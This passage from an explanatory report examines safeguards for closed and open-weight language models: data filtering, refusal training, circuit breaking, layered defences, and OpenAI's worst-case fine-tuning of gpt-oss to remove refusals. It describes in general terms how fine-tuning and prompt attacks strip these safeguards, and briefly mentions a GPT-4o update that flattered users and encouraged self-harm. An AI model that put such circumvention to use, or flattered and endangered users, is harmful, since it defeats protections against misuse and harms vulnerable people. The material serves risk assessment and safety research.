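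The claim about facts would be weakened if a larger model, well filtered from the start, could work out the missing facts from neighbouring subjects. The claim about tendencies would fail if restoring a filtered-out behaviour took as much fine-tuning as restoring the biology did. The studies so far differ in subject, model size and measure of success, and any of these could explain the contrast. A cleaner experiment would remove toxic text from one copy of a training set and weapons-related biology from another, give the resulting models identical refusal training, and score attempts to comply separately from correct answers.

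## Combining safeguards for closed and released models

Ignorance, trained refusal and suppression are vulnerable to different attacks, so a developer who combines them can hope that one will stop an attacker who gets past another. Engineers call this defence in depth. It is also called the Swiss cheese model, because the holes in a stack of slices rarely line up.

### What a second layer adds

Suppose that each of two safeguards stops 90% of harmful attempts. The share that gets past both is:

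$$P(\text{past both}) = P(\text{past the first}) \times P(\text{past the second} \mid \text{past the first})$$

Suppose two safeguards each let through 10% of attempts when used alone. If they fail independently, 1% of attempts get past both. If whatever defeats the first always defeats the second, 10% get through and the second safeguard adds nothing. Most real pairs probably lie in between. For example, if 40% of the attempts that get past the first also get past the second, 4% succeed.

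Even if each attempt has only a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, since 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ is about 0.63. A company that closes the account after five attempts cuts the chance to about 5%. Someone who runs a downloaded copy can try as often as their hardware allows.

These averages also apply only if attackers don't know which methods work. An attacker who knows of one action that disables both safeguards will choose it and succeed nearly every time. The tests of each one give a rough idea of which safeguards fail together.

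| What the attacker does | Trained refusal | Circuit breaking | Ignorance | The provider's filters and monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disguises the request | Often fails | Usually holds | Holds | May miss it |
| Pastes in a passage with the answer | Holds if the model sees the danger | Holds | Fails | May notice the passage |
| Fine-tunes on harmless text | Weakens | Fails | Holds | Can check the text |
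| Fine-tunes on the missing subject | Weakens or fails | Fails | Fails, at a cost | Can reject the text |
| Runs a downloaded copy | Holds until someone removes it | Holds until someone removes it | Holds until someone teaches the subject | Gone |

Refusal and circuit breaking both come from post-training, and further training can undo both, so together they protect little more than either would alone against someone who can fine-tune the model. Combining refusal with ignorance works better, because neither a disguised request nor fine-tuning on harmless data gives the model the missing knowledge. Both safeguards still fail if an attacker fine-tunes the model on the missing subject, since that training also tends to weaken refusals.

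Refusal and a provider's request filter are separate, but both have to judge whether a request looks harmful, so a good disguise may get past both. The models in *BioSecBench-Refusal* refused some requests that the filters had let through, so the two don't always agree. Those extra refusals add no safety when the request is a routine research task.

### Filtering and circuit breaking in one model

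O'Brien and colleagues tested combining safeguards by applying circuit breaking to models they had trained on filtered text. Some versions also had latent adversarial training. They compared these models with ones that had only one of the safeguards.

The combination helped most against the prompt with 16 worked examples and the attack that disturbed the model's activations while it ran. Against other attacks, the combined models did about as well as the filtered ones, with perhaps a slight gain against fine-tuning.

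The combined model did well wherever either safeguard alone did well, which is useful when nobody knows which attack to expect. The results don't show the multiplication in the calculation above, but the experiment could hardly have shown it, because the filtered models already did no better than guessing on the questions without answer choices, and a second safeguard can't push a score much below that. A larger model, with more knowledge to suppress, would be a better test.

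The value of the combination depends on an attacker's access to the model, because fine-tuning the model and then supplying a passage in the prompt defeated the combination as well. A company that keeps the weights and doesn't sell fine-tuning benefits from both safeguards. Anyone who holds the weights can easily remove circuit breaking, leaving only the model's ignorance as a safeguard.

### Layers around a hosted model

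A company that runs a model on its own servers can add safeguards outside the model. It first decides who can have an account and which version of the model they can use. A filter then screens the prompt, the model may refuse, and another filter can screen the reply. The company can also monitor for patterns across many requests, including a harmful task split into innocent-looking pieces. If it finds misuse, it can ban the account and change its safeguards.

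The company can also replace the model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version.

Filtering the training data is still useful to a company that keeps its model closed. O'Brien and colleagues expect that classifiers will greatly reduce successful attacks through prompts but won't stop them all, and a prompt that gets through does less damage if the model knows less. Thieves might also steal the weights, which would remove all the safeguards outside the model without warning.

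It may also be easier to show that a model is ignorant than to show that its refusals will hold. Some researchers want developers to write safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system's risk is acceptable. A developer who relies on refusal has to argue that no prompt will get past it, but nobody can try every prompt. O'Brien and colleagues cite several papers which argue that a model's resistance to many kinds of tampering is strong evidence that it lacks an ability. They think data filtering could help a developer make that argument for a closed model, though they showed only that their own filtered models withstood the attacks they tried.

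### What is left after publication

Publishing the weights removes most of these layers at once.

| Safeguard | While the company keeps the weights | After publication |
|---|---|---|
| Filters on prompts and replies | Screen every request | Anyone running the model can switch them off |
| Monitoring | Shows misuse across accounts | Gone |
| Identity checks and bans | Shut out known abusers | Gone, except at firms that host the model for others |
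| Early access for vetted users | Limits who can use dangerous abilities | Over once anyone can download the model |
| Updates and withdrawal | Reach every user at once | Reach only people who choose the new version |
| Trained refusal and suppression | Have to withstand prompts | Last until someone removes them |
| Ignorance | Has to withstand prompts and search | Lasts until someone teaches the model |

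Some developers publish a filter along with the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* names Alibaba, IBM and Nvidia among those with companion safety models. Such a filter helps a firm stop its own customers from misusing a chatbot. Tse and colleagues add that it can prevent accidental misuse and deter unskilled attackers, though anyone with the weights can bypass it.

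If a hosted model's outer layers stop 90% of attempts and its refusals stop 90% of the rest, 1% get through. Once someone has downloaded the model and stripped its refusals, every attempt can draw on whatever knowledge the model has. Ignorance is then almost the only built-in safeguard left, and it is a modest one, because fine-tuning undid it for well under $100 in computing in the largest models that researchers have tested.

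Releasing a model's weights is also permanent. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* contrasts OpenAI's reversal of the GPT-4o update with its release of gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than three million times a month. OpenAI could stop distributing gpt-oss, but it can't delete the existing copies. Finding a vulnerability after release doesn't help much either. CBS News reported that in 2026 Mindgard, a company that tests AI systems, spent a week jailbreaking an open-weight Kimi model and then alerted its developer, Moonshot. Moonshot could correct the version it hosts, but people running their own copies would get the correction only if they installed the new version.

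Sites that share models have some control over released copies. Hugging Face can take down a copy that breaks its rules, but large sites struggle to find such copies among thousands of uploads. Tse and colleagues note that the original model's restrictions on use don't reliably carry over to altered versions that people upload. Researchers are also working on watermarks in the weights and on tests to identify which model another was derived from. These could help investigators trace a model after misuse, but fine-tuning or merging models can erase many watermarks.

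Some safeguards lie outside the model and still work after it is released. Companies that make DNA to order can screen orders, and software firms can fix the flaws that attackers would use. Guerra of RAND pointed out that a biological attacker also needs materials and laboratory work. Tse and colleagues call such protections societal resilience, and would let a developer release a more capable model in a society that has more of them.

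### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before publishing a model, a developer needs to know what it could do after an attacker has modified it. OpenAI tried to find this out before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical attacker with technical skill, data on harmful subjects and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could do extensive further training but could not build such a model from scratch.

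The researchers first trained gpt-oss to comply with unsafe requests, which cut its refusal rate to nearly zero and left its general abilities about the same. They then trained one version on biology, giving it a web browser, and another on computer security. They tested the biology version on four sets of questions, covering practical knowledge, finding errors in laboratory methods, solving experimental problems, and the stages of creating a biological threat.

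The fourth set is a clear example of refusal hiding what a model knows. The released model scored 0% because it refused to answer, while experts scored about 20%. After the extra training, the model scored higher than the experts. Wallace and colleagues attribute the improvement on biology tests partly to the model no longer refusing and partly to greater ability. The model still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory methods, despite training aimed at that task.

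OpenAI's benchmark for danger was o3, a closed model it had judged to be below its "High" level for biology. A model at the High level could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The modified gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on practical knowledge and lower on the other three sets. In separate tests with SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average and, with a browser, 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1, an open-weight Chinese model. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach the High level even with this training.

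The test was much harder than asking a released model harmful questions and counting refusals, which is what earlier open-weight developers had mostly reported. It probably overstated gpt-oss's lead over other open models, because the researchers didn't give those models the same training. The researchers also never trained gpt-oss on the documents that OpenAI had filtered out of pretraining, and they acknowledge that doing so might have improved the model further. OpenAI therefore thoroughly tested what the model could do once it stopped refusing, but only partly tested what it could do once it learned the missing material.

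Wallace and colleagues also want developers to consider a model's absolute risk, as well as the risk it adds to that of existing models. If each developer may publish a model slightly better than the best open one, the limit rises with every release, and twenty increases of 2% would raise it by nearly half. They also thought that even small open models might reach the High level if progress continued at the same pace.

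### What developers say they leave out

OpenAI filtered gpt-oss's pretraining data with the filters it had built for GPT-4o, which remove harmful content, especially on hazardous biology. It also cut several biology collections roughly in half. To see what this cut did, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in this way. After the same training to remove refusals, the two models did about equally well on biology.

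The August survey counts this as a case in which filtering didn't work. That is fair for the halving, but the comparison is little evidence about the GPT-4o filters, because the paper doesn't say that o4-mini went without them. Halving the biology text is also a weak intervention. It should reduce a model's ability in biology no more than halving all of its training text, which would remove half the biology too. Rathi and Radford's document filter had the effect of cutting training thirtyfold, and their token filter had a far larger one.

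Wallace and colleagues find the same result somewhat reassuring, because an attacker who trains gpt-oss on more biology text may not gain much quickly. This seems reasonable for ordinary biology, which was already common in the model's training data, but less convincing for the specialist documents that the filters removed completely.

Developers of biological models have gone further. They left a large set of viral proteins out of the training data for ESM3-open, a protein model, and did much the same with viral genomes for Evo 2. According to Maiwald and colleagues, the omission made ESM3-open much worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins but hardly affected its predictions for other proteins. In 2025, Black and colleagues fine-tuned Evo 2 on some of the missing genomes and improved several dual-use abilities. Since no unfiltered Evo 2 exists for comparison, nobody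 knows how much of the lost ability they restored.

Most developers of language models disclose much less. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* examined the reports on ten of the most downloaded model families of 2025, each from a different organisation. Six mentioned choosing training data for safety. Alibaba and Google each wrote one to three sentences about it; OpenAI, Nvidia and Microsoft each wrote a paragraph; and IBM wrote a section. Some of these passages were about choosing data for later training, which is less likely to keep a model ignorant. None of the ten reports mentioned training against tampering, releasing the model in stages or tracing its copies. Developers may have taken measures that they didn't report.

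The survey's count ends in October 2025, but two Chinese developers have since disclosed more. In August 2026 Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages, citing dual-use risks. Vetted security partners tested the model first, then more users got access through Z.AI's servers, and the company published the weights after finishing its safety evaluations. Moonshot disclosed internal scores for Kimi K3.1 Pro with and without its measures against hacking, so outsiders can see how much those measures achieved. The brief disclosures of 2025 mostly lacked such figures.

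### Hacking and ordinary programming

Filtering training data works best when a dangerous ability depends on facts in a limited set of documents. Hacking may not depend on such a limited set. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists as an open question whether filtering can limit abilities closely tied to useful ones, such as offensive hacking, which is tied to defensive security. Defenders look for the same flaws as attackers, often with the same tools.

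OpenAI's test of gpt-oss gives some evidence about what a model needs for hacking. Wallace and colleagues trained a cybersecurity version of the model on 264 puzzles from competitions where players break into deliberately flawed programs. Its performance on professional-level puzzles improved slightly, within the margin of error. They also tested it on five simulated networks that each require an attack in several steps. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any without hints.

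The model failed because it wasted time on slow commands, gave up too early, misused its tools and ignored hints, problems that have little to do with security. When it had a browser, it didn't search in 74% of cases, and searching turned up something helpful in only 4%. It hadn't refused any of the security tasks even before the extra training, so removing refusals made no difference.

This suggests that the model was limited by weak general skill at long tasks, and that it lacked few of the facts a filter could remove. If so, a model will improve at hacking as it improves at programming, whatever its developer filters out, which may be why Kimi K3.1 Pro kept most of its hacking ability. The evidence from gpt-oss is indirect, because nobody compared it with a copy trained without security text, and a model that is better at long tasks might be limited by missing specialist knowledge instead.

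Safeguards outside the model may matter more in cybersecurity than in biology. Wallace and colleagues estimated that their model would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve three-quarters of them. A well-equipped attacker could make that many attempts while searching a copy of some software for flaws, but doing so against a live system would probably attract attention. Monitoring a company's network therefore helps protect it whether the attacker's model is open or closed.

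### Deciding when to publish

Tse and colleagues propose that developers judge a release by where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do after modification, and how well society can absorb the harm. Publication makes the first two worse, so they want a wider safety margin for open models.

They sort models into three zones:

- **Green:** the risk stays broadly acceptable even for versions that someone has stripped or maliciously fine-tuned. The developer can publish the weights.
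- **Yellow:** the risk is tolerable only with further measures. The developer can release the model in stages, limit it to vetted researchers or host it while deciding.
- **Red:** the model crosses a limit that the developer has set for a subject such as biological threats. The developer suspends the release.

The yellow zone is awkward for an open-weight developer because its controls end when the weights become public. It works best as a temporary stage. Before fully publishing a model, the developer needs good reason to think modified copies will be safe enough without those controls.

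Under the framework, developers should also attack their own models before release by fine-tuning, editing, merging and compressing them, and repeat the tests after any important change in training or tools. It recommends filtering pretraining data as one of the most durable defences, but only alongside other safeguards. It relies on an overall judgement and gives no numerical limits, so two developers could put the same model in different zones. Z.AI, which helped write the framework, also publishes its own models.

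Developers could also publish only part of a system for a time. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* describes a split arrangement, in which some of the model's layers run on the user's computer and the rest on the company's servers. This keeps the company in control, but constantly sending data between the two slows the model down, and attackers can easily reconstruct the withheld part if it is small. Another option is to encrypt the weights so that only approved inputs work, but this is practical only for models with tens of millions of weights. The survey treats both methods as possible steps towards full release. Users can't run the whole model independently under either method, so neither counts as an open-weight release.

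### The dispute over open release

The question became a public dispute in July 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia, other tech giants caution against open-source AI ban in open letter* (2026) linked the dispute to a report that some officials in the Trump administration wanted to limit the use of open models. Many of the most popular open models are Chinese. A group of companies led by Nvidia and Microsoft responded with a letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported that Google and OpenAI signed within days, although they mostly sell closed models, and that Anthropic did not sign. The letter had 235 signatories by 2 August, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026).

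The letter's case is partly commercial. Companies that hold the weights can control their data, adapt the model and avoid depending on one supplier. Fortune (2026) reported that the group also presented open models as a way for the United States to keep its lead in technology. The main safety argument is that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability to find and repair weaknesses. Hugging Face's use of open models to investigate a break-in to its own systems supports this.

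In the version published by Microsoft (2026), the signatories accept that open models carry "real and distinct risks" and that altered copies are hard to trace or reverse. They object to prohibition as the remedy and point out that closed models are not inherently safe, since people can misuse them or break into the companies that hold them.

Other benefits matter more to people outside large companies. Tse and colleagues mention hospitals or firms that must keep sensitive data on site, speakers of languages that commercial developers neglect, and researchers who need to examine a model's internal workings. Much of the evidence on safeguards depends on access to model weights. Deeb and Roger tested whether unlearning removes knowledge by downloading and retraining Llama 3 8B, and O'Brien and colleagues published their filtered models so that others could attack them.

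The first reason to withhold a model is that a company can publish it later but can't undo publication. If the company waits too long, users lose some months of benefit, but if it publishes too early, the harm may be permanent. Waiting also gives defenders time to repair software or improve screening. O'Brien and colleagues and the August survey both put open models about 6 to 12 months behind closed ones, which roughly indicates how much time one company can gain by waiting. It gains less if another developer publishes a similar model in the meantime.

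The survey reports that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. The evidence that open models contribute to harm from weapons is much weaker, and it is unclear how much risk they add to what attackers could do with closed models.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered the letter in a blog post a few days later. He disagreed that open weights make it easier to develop safeguards, writing that "it seems at least as likely to me that the opposite will be true", as CBS News reported. Both sides have a commercial interest, since Nvidia sells the chips that run downloaded models and Anthropic sells access to closed ones.

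Open weights have helped researchers discover how easily refusal training and unlearning fail, which developers of closed models also need to know. But this research has not yet produced a safeguard that survives determined fine-tuning of a published model, so its lessons are easier to apply to models that stay on a company's servers.

The letter's argument about defenders is also stronger for computer security than for biology. A defender who finds a software flaw with an open model can often repair it quickly, while a vaccine takes far longer to develop and distribute. A developer could therefore publish a model that lacks the most dangerous biology knowledge but keeps its security skills, and host a full version for vetted laboratories. This would suit filtering, which works better on biology than it seems to on hacking. The developer would still have to decide how much hacking ability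 to publish, and there the choice between immediate and staged release matters more than what the developer filters out.
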